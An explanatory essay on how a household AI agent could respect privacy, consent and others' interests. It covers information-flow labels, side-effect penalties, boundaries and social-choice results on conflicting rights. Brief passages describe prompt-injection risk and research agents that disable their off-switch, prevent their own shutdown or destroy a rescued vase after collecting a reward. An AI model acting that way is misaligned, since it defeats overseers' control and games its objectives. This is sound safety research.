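The update is addressed to Ben and Carla, but Carla isn't allowed to see the bank statement, so the system blocks it. The agent can send the update to Ben alone, or start again without the statement and write to them both.

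Step 3 compares two lists, which ordinary software can do exactly. It works even if a stranger's email has tricked the model, because the model can still send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The hard part is choosing the labels. Somebody has to decide whether Carla may read the landlord's email, and if a label is wrong, the software will consistently give wrong answers.

### How the set of readers shrinks

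The agent's search also returned Ben's payslip, which only Ben may read, and a draft lease that only Ana and her next landlord may read. Including the payslip among the update's sources reduces its permitted readers from Ana and Ben to Ben alone, and including the lease as well leaves none. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the agent from sending the update even to Ana.

This happens even if the update says only that the van comes at nine. Nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs a language model used to write a given sentence, so it is safest to assume it used them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every restriction and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

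The number of people allowed to read every source can fall quickly as an agent combines more sources. As a rough calculation, suppose ten people are involved and each has an 80% chance of being allowed to read any one source, independently of the others. The expected number allowed to read all n sources is then 10 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about five people for three sources and one for ten. Real permissions overlap more, since the same few people tend to be on every list, so the number would fall more slowly, but a single mailbox search can easily add fifty emails as sources.

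Costa and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping restricted data out of the model's context. Their system, FIDES, can store what a tool returns in a variable and give the planning model only the variable's name. Once Ben agrees, Ana's agent could attach his payslip to an email without the operator's model receiving its contents, and the agent's other messages would keep their wider labels.

When the agent needs information from a restricted file, FIDES can ask a second, isolated model that may answer only in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy can then restrict the answer less than the file, because one bit carries little information. This works well against an attacker who wants the whole document, but it protects Ben less well, because the letting agency may only want to know whether he earns at least €3,000 a month, and a yes or no would tell it that.

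Another approach is to estimate which text the model actually used. *GIF* (2026) scores how strongly each labelled piece of text influenced an output, and can then let a language model decide whether to release that output. This should allow many harmless messages about vans that the exact rule would block. But it also relies on a fallible model to decide the exceptions, where the exact rule was most useful.

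Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say that controls of this kind, which track whether data is trustworthy as well as who may read it, have cut completed tasks by up to 30% on a standard benchmark. They argue that this comparison is unfair because an agent without such controls has to ask a person before every consequential step. A basic agent running OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of tasks without asking anyone, while their own label-aware design completed 59.1%. Labels can reduce the number of questions because the system needs to ask only when a check fails.

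### Who may relax a label

Security researchers call relaxing a label declassification, and every practical system needs a way to do it. Otherwise the agent could never send Ben's payslip to a letting agency, even with his permission.

The systems described above leave this mostly to the user. Kolluri and colleagues allow a message if all its recipients may read it or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, and they count the user as trusted. So if Ana writes "send Ben's payslip to the agency", the message passes on the second condition without a check of Ben's label. This is reasonable in a system meant to stop outsiders from hijacking the agent, but it treats Ana as having authority over Ben's data that she doesn't have. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter setting that requires both conditions, and an agent that handles other people's data should use that one.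 Only the person whom the label protects should be able to relax it.

Kolluri and colleagues considered letting people relax the label on a piece of data for all later uses, and decided against it. Whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation that they prefer approval of each call. *Agent libOS* (2026) goes further and ties each release to one sender, one destination and one exact content, after which it expires. Earlier work sorted the rules for such releases by what someone releases, who may do so, where and when. Ben's permission would fill in those four like this:

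| Question | Ben's release |
| --- | --- |
| What | This one payslip, unopened by the agent |
| Who | Ben, in a message the agent can verify |
| Where | The letting agency's address for applications |
| When | Once, before 1 March, for the joint application |

A label that only lists permitted readers couldn't express this. If the system added the agency to the payslip's label, the agent could also send the payslip with Ana's own application, which the table of norms forbids.

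Labels don't control what the agency does with data after delivery, as *Agent libOS* acknowledges. They also don't cover everything an observer can infer. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or summarises, but an observer may still learn a little from the order of the agent's actions. If the agent looks at Ben's payslip and then cancels the viewing of an expensive flat, the letting agency can infer that Ben's pay may be too low for the rent.

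### One person's access, a whole group's screen

Most systems check permissions against one person when the agent fetches data. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation in which this goes wrong. A chief financial officer (CFO) puts an agent in a Slack channel, where it uses her access. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent opens budget sheets and executive salary schedules, which the CFO is allowed to see, and its answer reveals the chief executive's pay to everyone in the channel.

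No attacker was involved. The access check returned the correct result for the condition it tested, but it should also have tested who would read the reply.

Kolhe's remedy is to intersect the channel members' permissions and let the agent fetch only what all of them may see. This is the same test as in step 3 above, R ⊆ S(x), but the system applies it before the agent reads anything. The salaries never enter the model's context, so the model can't reveal them and they can't restrict its other answers. Kolhe builds products for this at Okta, an identity company, and so has an interest in the remedy. The four real security flaws cited alongside the scenario resemble it less than they appear to, since they involved attackers who extracted data or impersonated users, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

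In Ana's flat, the channel is a group chat with Ben and Carla. Carla asks whether the household account can cover the van. The agent could look up the €6,000 balance, but it shouldn't fetch it in the chat because Carla has no right to see it. It can message Ana and Ben separately.

The remedy depends on permissions matching what people are entitled to know. If Ben had once sent his payslip to both Ana and Carla by mistake, everyone in the chat would have access to a copy, and an intersection of access rights would let the agent discuss his salary there. The audience can also change. A new flatmate who joins the chat next month may be able to read everything the agent has already written there. In a large group, a single guest with little access can leave the agent with almost nothing it may tell the others.

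### Consent to flows that nobody foresaw

The agent can easily ask Ben about his payslip, since it is one document about one man whom the agent can reach. Most flows are more complicated. Suppose Ana asks for van quotes and the agent sends six companies the address, the date and the furniture list. That makes 18 flows, and each also concerns Ben and Carla, who live there and own some of the furniture. Asking them both about every flow would take 36 questions, although Ana could have got the quotes with six phone calls without asking either of them.

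Jenkins and colleagues think that asking for explicit consent for every decision would fail as cookie banners have, because people would click through out of habit. They also point out that recipients keep the information they were given even when an attempt fails. If an agent gives a restaurant the user's address and the booking falls through, the restaurant still has the address. Likewise, five of the six van companies won't get the job but will know which day a flat in Ana's building stands empty. If Ben then withdraws his consent, the message may not reach everyone who has stored the information, or other agents still acting on it.

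A single blanket consent has the opposite fault, as Matt Robb found with "Allow Always". A middle option is for people to consent to a kind of flow, described in the same fields as a norm. In answer to one question, Ben might agree that van companies may see the furniture list for a quote, and the full address only after Ana has booked a van. This also reduces what the agent discloses, because a postcode is enough for a quote. Releasing the payslip is a sensitive decision, and for such decisions Jenkins and colleagues suggest authenticating consent instead of accepting a plain "yes", though they leave open where the threshold for asking should lie.

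Some information describes several people, such as an email about a quarrel between Ben and Carla. If Ben agrees to disclose the email and Carla objects, the agent needs a rule for deciding whether to share it.

The agent can't ask everyone who has written to Ana for permission to share what they wrote, and each request would reveal that she is moving. The norm under which they wrote protects them, as does the agent's willingness to leave things out. Suppose a neighbour emailed Ana that the van may use his parking space on 28 February because he will be in hospital. He offered the space for the move, so without asking him, the agent may tell the van company which space to use and on which day, but it leaves out the reason.

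## Measuring effects on others that no listed right covers

The movers will need the lift in Ana's building for most of a morning, so a neighbour will have to carry her pushchair down four flights of stairs. The neighbour has no claim against Ana, because every resident may use the lift to move furniture. The list of rights therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer an afternoon slot, even if it costs the same.

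Adding a right not to be delayed would protect the neighbour, but any resident could then stop the move, because a claim works as a veto. Nobody could list every possible burden in advance, either. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relates this difficulty to the frame problem, the old AI puzzle of how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room doesn't want it to break a vase on the way, but to rule out all such damage they would have to list everything in the room.

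Several researchers have instead tried to limit an agent's effects directly, without first deciding who has a right to what.

### Penalising side effects

Side effects are changes that the task didn't require. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure them with a method called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of extra goals, which may have nothing to do with its task, and check how much each action changes its ability to achieve them:

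penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here, s is the current situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at extra goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. R is what the action contributes to the task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The scale can be the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the units don't matter.

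Suppose Ana's agent considers cancelling the flat's internet contract, which contributes 0.4 to the task. Its extra goals are to hold a video call, download a film and get the plants watered. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each goal. If it cancels, it could score 2, 3 and 10. The penalty is 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, which is divided by a scale of 30 to give 0.5 and then multiplied by λ. With λ = 0.5, cancelling scores 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the agent cancels the contract. With λ = 1, cancelling scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the agent keeps the contract.

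The extra goals don't need to be well chosen, because important changes, such as breaking something, tend to interfere with many goals at once. When Turner and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares, five randomly generated goals were enough. But when the agent was made too cautious, with λ above 1, it never finished its task, because finishing ended the simulation and left it unable to pursue any other goal.

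The formula penalizes increases in ability as well as decreases. A penalty on decreases alone wouldn't deter an agent from preventing its own shutdown, because doing so makes it better able to achieve almost any goal. The drawback is that the formula also penalizes harmless improvements, such as faster internet.

A bigger problem for Ana's household is that the Qᵢ describe what the agent could do, not what Ben or the neighbours could. Cancelling the internet affects the Qᵢ because the agent's own goals depend on it, but the busy lift hardly affects them because software doesn't need to move between floors.

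### What counts as doing nothing

The symbol ∅ looks harmless, but researchers disagree about what to compare an action with. They call this comparison the baseline.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent even when the hands of a clock move. Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open causes a similar problem. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. If the customer ate the sushi, any later task involving it would be impossible, so the agent takes it off the belt.

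Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal. Without the robot, the vase would be gone, so an intact vase counts as a side effect for as long as it exists. The robot therefore has a reason to throw the vase away after collecting its reward.

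They therefore prefer a third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. A basic version of their agent, which looked only one step ahead, still disabled its off-switch, because one step later it would have been running whether or not it had done so. They suggest forecasting several steps ahead.

Krakovna and colleagues reply with the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a forecast, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty because, once the door is open, doing nothing also breaks the vase. They recommend the second baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

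Ana's agent could run into all three problems.

| Situation | Compared with the starting state | Compared with never having acted | Compared with doing nothing from now on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben is about to eat the last of his food | Reason to stop him | No reason to interfere | No reason to interfere |
| The agent stopped a clearance firm from taking Ana's bicycle, as she asked | Reason to keep the bicycle safe | Reason to send the firm back | Reason to keep the bicycle safe |
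| The agent unlocked the front door for the movers, who have now left | Reason to lock it | Reason to lock it | No reason to lock it |

Each baseline gives the wrong answer in one row, though most people would get every row right. For this household, the third baseline seems the best choice if the specification also uses its list of outstanding duties. Unlocking the door can add a duty to lock it again, and then the specification doesn't need the penalty to make the agent do so.

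Doing nothing can also cause harm. If the agent has told Dina to come at six to see the sofa and then does nothing, she will find the door locked. Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline to represent what happens by default and don't claim that it is safe. They leave open how to choose a baseline.

Their own method rewards an agent for staying able to do future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible if it had never acted. In the gridworlds where they could calculate this reward exactly, the agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state did no better than an unprotected one whenever the task required an irreversible action. A neural-network approximation, which can handle larger problems, was less reliable. In the hardest gridworld, the agent using it caused about one side effect per attempt,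 compared with three for an unprotected agent.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a related idea to a block-moving robot, which does a little extra work now to avoid placing a block where its next task would require moving it again. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty for language-model agents. Their method compares each action with a cautious default and adjusts λ after each outcome. They report that violations stayed close to the chosen rate in coding tasks and games.

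### Penalising other people's losses

The neighbour with the pushchair needs a measure that includes her own situation. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's expected future welfare to the agent's reward. Leaving out discounting, the formula is:

total = α₁ × agent's own reward + α₂ × expected value of the final state to others

α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. The agent has no exact description of what other people want, so it uses a set of possibilities, each with a probability. It can also give each person a separate weight.

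In one experiment, two agents each have to make a box in a factory, and they share its only key. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24, but the second can't finish and scores −123. If the first agent returns the key, it scores −25 and the second scores −33. With the weight on its own score (α₁) fixed at 1, the first agent returns the key whenever its weight on the second agent's score is above 1/90, because it loses 1 point and the second gains 90. When that weight is above 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first. Their scores then swap to −33 and −25, so the total stays the same.

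Giving one person a high weight can also hurt someone else. In another gridworld, the shortest path to an exit crosses Alice's garden. An agent that gives her no weight tramples her flowers, and one that gives her a weight of 1 walks around them. With a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way too.

Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that counts losses but gives no credit for improving people's lives. Applied to the sofa, with w as the weight on other people's losses, it becomes:

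score = Ana's gain − w × others' losses

If the owners split Dina's €300 equally, Ana gains €100 and Ben loses €150. Carla gains €40, which this formula leaves out. The last column of the table shows the result if her gain also counts, at the same weight.

| Weight | Others' losses only | Others' losses and gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 − 75 = +25, sell | 100 − 75 + 20 = +45, sell |
| 0.8 | 100 − 120 = −20, refuse | 100 − 120 + 32 = +12, sell |
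| 1 | 100 − 150 = −50, refuse | 100 − 150 + 40 = −10, refuse |

The result depends on the weight and on whose gains count. If Dina would have paid €320, she gains €20 from the sale, and including her at a weight of 1 changes the result from −10 to +10. These figures also depend on Ben's valuation of €250. He could have said €400, and an agent that guessed the figure without asking him could be wrong by just as much. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales and that suitable weights may be hard to choose. They don't address how an agent would learn a realistic set of other people's values.

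Under a property rule, the agent must refuse the sale unless Ben consents, whatever the weight. A finite weight can't reproduce his veto, because a high enough price would outweigh his loss. An infinite weight would reproduce it, but would also block the move over a neighbour's one-minute wait for the lift.

The agent should therefore apply the listed rights first and use the score only to choose among the remaining actions, such as which time slot to book for the movers. Suppose a morning slot is worth €40 more to Ana than an afternoon one, but it would delay six neighbours at a cost of €10 each. If the neighbours' costs have a weight of 1, the morning scores 40 − 60 = −20, so the agent books the afternoon. If the weight is 0.5, the morning scores 40 − 30 = +10, so the agent books the morning.

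A weight of 1 seems a sensible default for small burdens that people impose on one another, though one could argue for the lower weight because the agent works for Ana. Suppose all seven residents have agents that use the lower weight, and each moves out once. Each resident gains €40 from their own move and loses €60 from the others' moves, so everyone ends up €20 worse off. A weight of 1 avoids this.

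A sum in euros is still a crude measure of the harm of being stuck upstairs. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes another version, which counts the tasks other people can still start. Its example of considerate behaviour is a robot cook in a student kitchen that cleans up and leaves some milk for others. For Ana's agent, this could mean checking whether each neighbour can still leave the building. The paper restates the group's earlier work and adds no experiments with language-model agents.

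### Boundaries around people

Another proposal is to judge an effect by how it reaches a person rather than how much it harms them. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains AI researcher Andrew Critch's definition of boundaries, which uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings, so that once you know the state of the inside and the blanket, the surroundings provide no further information about what the inside will do next.

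When a lamp shines on someone, it affects their brain only through the signal their eyes send. The lamp is outside the blanket, the brain is inside, and the eyes are part of the blanket itself. Critch's blanket is directed, meaning it has one part for incoming influence, such as the senses, and another for outgoing influence, such as speech and movement.

Infiltration is influence that gets in without passing through the blanket. At each step, Critch measures it as:

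infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

V is the person's inside, A their actions, P their perceptions and E their surroundings. I is conditional mutual information, which here measures how many bits the surroundings add to a prediction of the person's next state that already uses everything after the vertical bar.

Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. If it affects the brain only through the eyes, infiltration is 0 bits. But suppose the person's eyes are shut, and someone connects the lamp to an electrode that switches a brain cell on and off as the lamp goes on and off. The brain then receives one bit about the lamp that the eyes couldn't have supplied, so infiltration is 1 bit.

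However, the formula can fail to detect the electrode. If the person's eyes are open and register the lamp perfectly, the lamp's state adds no information to what the eyes already provide, so infiltration is 0 bits even though the electrode is still working. A better test would be to cover the eyes or switch the lamp and see what changes in the brain. This is one reason to define boundaries through interventions instead of correlations.

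Real boundaries also leak. Airborne viruses, for example, affect people in ways they can't control, so any rule against infiltration needs a threshold for how much it allows.

### Whether boundaries could be enough

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher davidad proposes using limits of this kind to keep very powerful AI systems safe. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people could write down a fairly small set of understandable limits that a system could feasibly keep within, and that doing so would make human survival very likely. According to *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, he hopes that boundaries can supply most of these limits. They wouldn't let a system save people from cancer, which grows inside a person's boundary, but they could help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics.

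Human survival is a much lower standard than treating a flatmate fairly. If the agent sells Ben's sofa, he finds out by seeing that it's gone, so the sale hasn't bypassed his senses. A lie to Dina also reaches her through her eyes or ears. Extending Ben's boundary to his belongings would cover the sofa, but the agent would first have to know what belongs to him, and for that it needs the list of rights.

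An AI system would also have to find people's boundaries. The researcher Abram Demski objected that a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, while people and animals move. When a grasshopper jumps, different points in space make up its surface. Others replied that the blanket can consist of properties that move with the animal, and Demski later withdrew his objection. But somebody still has to identify those properties. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests using causal discovery, which infers causes from data and experiments. A researcher in that field told the paper's author that finding agents in the real world this way might be possible.

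Crossing a boundary isn't always wrong. A system that protected every boundary literally would stop a surgeon from removing a tumour, even with the patient's consent. Critch argues that a crossing isn't a violation if it respects the other side's own way of deciding. His example is two single-celled organisms that both open their membranes to exchange DNA. davidad accepts that the theory needs rules for consent but says he doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. In Ana's household, the list of rights already supplies these rules, since it records who has the power to permit what.

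Other harms cross no boundary. The air in the street lies inside nobody's boundary, so a rule that only protects boundaries gives no reason to keep it clean. Supporters of the proposal would add air and water as separate requirements. davidad's goal for a "night watchman", an AI system that guarantees everyone basic security and does nothing else, likewise includes access to natural resources. These additions are reasonable, but each one weakens the hypothesis's appeal, which was that a few simple limits might be enough.

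A harder case is an AI system that runs the whole economy until people can no longer manage without it, and then stops. People would die even though the system had not infiltrated anyone. One reply is that the system had promised its support, and breaking a promise that people have planned around takes something from them. That reply works only if there was a promise. The side-effect penalties also miss this case when the baseline is doing nothing from now on, because stopping then never incurs a penalty. On a household scale, an agent that has paid Ana and Ben's electricity bill for a year could stop, and they would find out when the power was cut off. Their specification should require the agent to give notice before it stops a regular payment.

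The philosopher William D'Alessandro points out that philosophers have worked on similar constraints at least since Nozick, and he encourages supporters of boundaries to read that literature before starting from scratch. davidad acknowledges that he got the phrase "night watchman" from Nozick. davidad has also suggested having a system minimise the number of boundary violations, but *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* rejects this idea. Nozick's side constraints would rule it out too, since such a system would commit one violation to prevent two.

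The boundaries proposal has been tested less than the penalties. The posts that set it out contain definitions and plans but no experiments. In March 2024, davidad called his original architecture largely outdated and referred readers to Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research agency ARIA.

D'Alessandro also recommends the philosophical literature on republicanism, which distinguishes interference from domination. Someone dominates another person if they could interfere whenever they liked, even if they never do. An agent with permanent access to Ana's mailbox dominates Ben in this sense, because it could open his payslip there at any time. None of the measures above would detect this, since nothing has happened to Ben yet. Ana could fix it by moving the payslip to a folder that the agent can't open.

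## Why rights conflict when one action affects several parties

Ana's agent can sell her desk without asking her flatmates, because none of them owns any of it. But it can't sell the sofa, because Ben's claim prevents a sale, so two co-owners who would gain from one get nothing. Better drafting wouldn't have avoided this. Economists and philosophers have proved that even very modest rights can conflict with each other or with something everyone wants. Their proofs show which actions an agent can safely handle one person at a time, and what goes wrong when it handles other actions that way.

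### Actions that change one person's part of the world

Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, describes a world in which such conflicts don't arise. Each person i has a small world of their own, Wᵢ, and the state of the whole world consists of one entry from each:

W = W₁ × W₂ × … × Wₙ

The × means every combination of entries is possible. Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007) uses the same product form, with one more component for features that aren't personal to anyone.

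A very short version of the household's state might be (Ana's desk, Ben's bicycle, Carla's boxes). A separable action changes only one entry. Selling the desk is separable because it changes (kept, kept, kept) to (sold, kept, kept).

A specification can govern separable actions one right-holder at a time, for three reasons:

1. Each action changes exactly one entry, so it has exactly one right-holder.
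2. The system looks up that person's rule and returns its answer. No second rule applies, so no two rules can disagree.
3. Every combination of entries is possible, so whatever one person chooses, the others can still choose as they like.

Listing each person's options separately also keeps the specification short. If three people each have ten options, the three lists contain 30 entries in total, while a list of every combination would contain 1,000.

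Parikh considers a second condition, that each person's welfare depends only on their own entry. It fails in his example, where Aditi walks to an ice cream shop and her mother worries about where she is. The first condition is about what an action changes, and the second is about what people care about. Either can fail without the other.

### Three things that won't split

The possible outcomes for the sofa don't have the product form. If each owner's third gets its own entry, "kept" or "sold", there are eight combinations. But Dina's offer is for the whole sofa, so only two of them are possible: all kept or all sold.

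The joint account breaks it differently. Ana's entry is the amount she spends, and Ben's is the amount he spends. Either could spend €4,000 over several payments, but not both, because the account contains only €6,000. Each euro Ana spends removes one of Ben's options.

Suppose the three flatmates keep an inventory of their furniture in a shared folder. Ana no longer needs the folder and tells her agent to get rid of it. If the agent calls delete(folder), Ben and Carla lose the inventory too. If it calls leave(folder), the folder disappears only from Ana's account. Both calls do what Ana asked, but only the second is separable. An agent that consulted only Ana's rule would allow either.

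### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved the best-known result about such conflicts. His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would rather make Prude read it.

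| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen assumes two principles. The first gives each man the right to decide whether he reads the book. If two outcomes differ only in whether he reads it, society must not choose the one he likes less while the other is available. The second is unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. Society must not choose an outcome if everyone prefers another that is available.

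Applying these principles gives:

1. Prude's right covers the choice between "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it". He prefers nobody, which rules out "Prude reads it".
2. Lewd's right covers the choice between "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it". He prefers to read it, which rules out "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", which rules out "Lewd reads it".

No outcome is left. With > for "beats", the result is a cycle:

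Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads > Lewd reads

The proof doesn't depend on the book. Take any four outcomes w, x, y and z. Give person 1 a right over the choice between x and y, and give person 2 a right over the choice between z and w. Now suppose they rank the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

- person 1: w, x, y, z
- person 2: y, z, w, x

Person 1's right makes x beat y, and person 2's makes z beat w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, so respecting unanimity completes the cycle x > y > z > w > x. If both rights cover the same two outcomes, disagreement about them is enough to create a conflict. So no rule can respect unanimity and give at least two people one such right each for every possible set of preferences, although many sets produce no conflict.

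The same problem can arise when society requires everyone's consent instead of giving each person a separate right. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, study rules under which society may rank one outcome above another only if everybody agrees. Suppose society needs everyone's consent to rank y or w above x or z. With the same two rankings as before, person 1 blocks y from ranking above x, person 2 blocks w from ranking above z, and unanimity again completes the cycle. Curello and Sinander work out exactly which sets of consent requirements avoid this. The conditions are strict, but some natural requirements meet them, including a single protected default like "keep the sofa unless all three owners agree to something else."

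### Giving up unanimity or trading rights

Sen concluded that someone who holds liberal values may have to give up unanimity. He later proposed a limited way to do this, which Suzumura sets out formally. A person counts as a liberal if he wants society to count only his preferences that are compatible with everyone's rights. Together, the two rights rank "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" last. If Prude is a liberal, he still refuses to read the book, but he withdraws his preference for reading it himself over letting Lewd read it. Unanimity then no longer applies, so Lewd reads it. One liberal is enough to resolve the conflict, as long as the rights don't conflict with each other.

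An agent could apply this idea by ignoring what Ben thinks Carla should read. The idea doesn't help with the sofa, because Ben wants to keep something that is partly his and isn't meddling in anyone else's affairs.

Harel and Nitzan suggested that the two men could swap decisions instead, since Prude minds Lewd reading the book more than he minds reading it himself. Prude would decide that Lewd doesn't read it, Lewd would decide that Prude does, and both would prefer this outcome to "Lewd reads". Suzumura rejects this as paternalism, since each man would control the other's reading to suit his own taste. That seems too harsh if both freely agreed, because people make contracts about each other's behaviour all the time. Suzumura's stronger objection is a case he constructs in which such a swap creates a contradiction between rights that were consistent before. An agent that has only worked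 out that two people would gain from a swap doesn't yet have their agreement to it.

### Two people and four shirts

Allan Gibbard showed that rights can contradict each other even without a requirement to respect unanimous preferences. A chapter by Suzumura, Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik gives an example with a conformist and a non-conformist. Each owns a white shirt and a blue one and has the right to choose which to wear. The conformist wants their shirts to match, and the non-conformist wants them to differ.

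In the next two tables, the conformist's colour comes first.

| Rank | Conformist | Non-conformist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | white–white | blue–white |
| 2 | blue–blue | white–blue |
| 3 | blue–white | white–white |
| 4 | white–blue | blue–blue |

Suppose again that having a right means getting the outcome you prefer whenever two outcomes differ only in your own shirt. There are four such pairs of outcomes.

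| Whose right | What the other man wears | He prefers | This rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformist | white | white–white | blue–white |
| Non-conformist | blue | blue–white | blue–blue |
| Conformist | blue | blue–blue | white–blue |
| Non-conformist | white | white–blue | white–white |

Every outcome is out, and the cycle is:

white–white > blue–white > blue–blue > white–blue > white–white

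The shirt example satisfies the product form because all four combinations are possible and each man's choice changes only his own entry. But it fails Parikh's second condition because each man cares about what the other is wearing. So even separable actions can produce contradictions if a right means getting one's preferred outcome.

Both conflicts involve a loop. In the shirt example, the four protected pairs form the loop, with the conformist and the non-conformist holding rights over alternate pairs. In the book example, the two rights form a line from "Prude reads" through "nobody reads" to "Lewd reads", and unanimity completes the loop by joining the ends. According to Suzumura, rights of this kind are consistent for all possible preferences exactly when they contain no loop that involves more than one right-holder. Someone writing a specification could have software search for loops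 before the agent starts work.

Gibbard considered a weaker right, which applies only if the holder wants the same thing whatever other people do. This removes the contradiction, but leaves neither man with a right over his own shirt, because the colour each prefers depends on the colour the other wears.

### Rights as permitted choices

A better reply is that the proofs use the wrong idea of a right. In 1974, Robert Nozick wrote that people exercise their rights as they choose, and that this fixes some features of the world. If someone with a right to live in either New York or Massachusetts chooses Massachusetts, he argued, society should no longer rank outcomes in which that person lives in New York. Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden formalized this idea in the 1980s, and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed it further in 1992.

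They describe rights with a game form, which has four parts:

- a set of players
- a set of strategies for each player
- a set of possible outcomes
- a function that gives one outcome for each combination of strategies

A person's right consists of being free to choose any admissible strategy, while everyone else has a duty not to prevent that choice and not to use an inadmissible strategy themselves. This description of a right doesn't refer to anyone's preferences. For example, a host may or may not invite a guest, and the guest may accept or decline, but extorting an invitation at gunpoint is inadmissible.

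Suppose the two men dress without knowing what the other will wear, and each tries to avoid his worst result. The conformist wears blue, because the worst he can then get is his third choice, while wearing white risks his fourth. By the same reasoning, the non-conformist wears white. The outcome is blue–white, but the conformist would have preferred white–white. If he had a right to the outcome he preferred, someone has violated it. But he chose his own shirt without interference, so it is hard to see who could have wronged him.

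The older definition also gives the conformist too much power. His two rights in the table above rule out both outcomes in which the shirts differ. If his right is instead a permitted choice, he can make sure that he isn't wearing white, or that he isn't wearing blue, but he can't make sure that the shirts match, because he doesn't control the other man's shirt.

Gibbard's contradiction therefore disappears, because each man picks a shirt, some outcome follows, and every right is respected. But the conflict with unanimity remains. To show this, Suzumura gives Prude and Lewd each a copy of the book, which restores the product form, and ranks the four outcomes as follows.

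| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Neither reads | Both read |
| 2 | Only Prude reads | Only Prude reads |
| 3 | Only Lewd reads | Only Lewd reads |
| 4 | Both read | Neither reads |

Regardless of what the other does, Prude is better off not reading and Lewd is better off reading. So only Lewd reads, although both would have preferred that only Prude did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura expected Sen's problem to persist "under virtually every plausible concept of individual right".

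Still, this problem is milder than the one Sen began with. Society now always has at least one permissible outcome, although the rights sometimes lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than some other one.

### One agent acting for both people

The reply works because each man chooses for himself. Someone else can exercise a right for its holder, as when a Hindu's family arranges the funeral he would have wanted. But if the conformist and the non-conformist both let one agent choose their clothes, the choices are no longer separate, and the agent picks one of the four outcomes directly.

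The conformist tells the agent to dress him in the same colour as the other man, and the non-conformist tells it to dress him in a different one. If both men start in white and the agent carries out each instruction in turn, it changes the non-conformist to blue, the conformist to blue, the non-conformist back to white, and the conformist back to white, and never stops. If it dresses each man only once, the one it dresses second always gets his way, so the result depends on the order.

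Ana and Ben could run into this problem if the same agent books each of them a morning or afternoon slot to view a flat. Ana wants to go with Ben, and Ben wants to go alone. If the agent treated both wishes as standing instructions, it would keep rebooking. It should ask each of them for a definite slot, without telling either what the other said, and then book both. Ana and Ben would then choose separately, as the reply assumes, though Ana may end up viewing the flat alone.

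A shared agent can also help, because it controls both choices. It could have Prude read the book and Lewd leave it alone, an outcome that both prefer but wouldn't reach separately. This would override what each man may decide for himself, so the agent needs both men to agree first. Suzumura compares two ways of dividing a cake among three children. Their father can cut three equal slices, or the children can discuss it and choose equal slices themselves. The slices are identical, but only the second method gives the children a say. If an agent correctly predicts what Ana, Ben and Carla would agree to and does it without asking them, it gives them no say, just as the father gives the children none.

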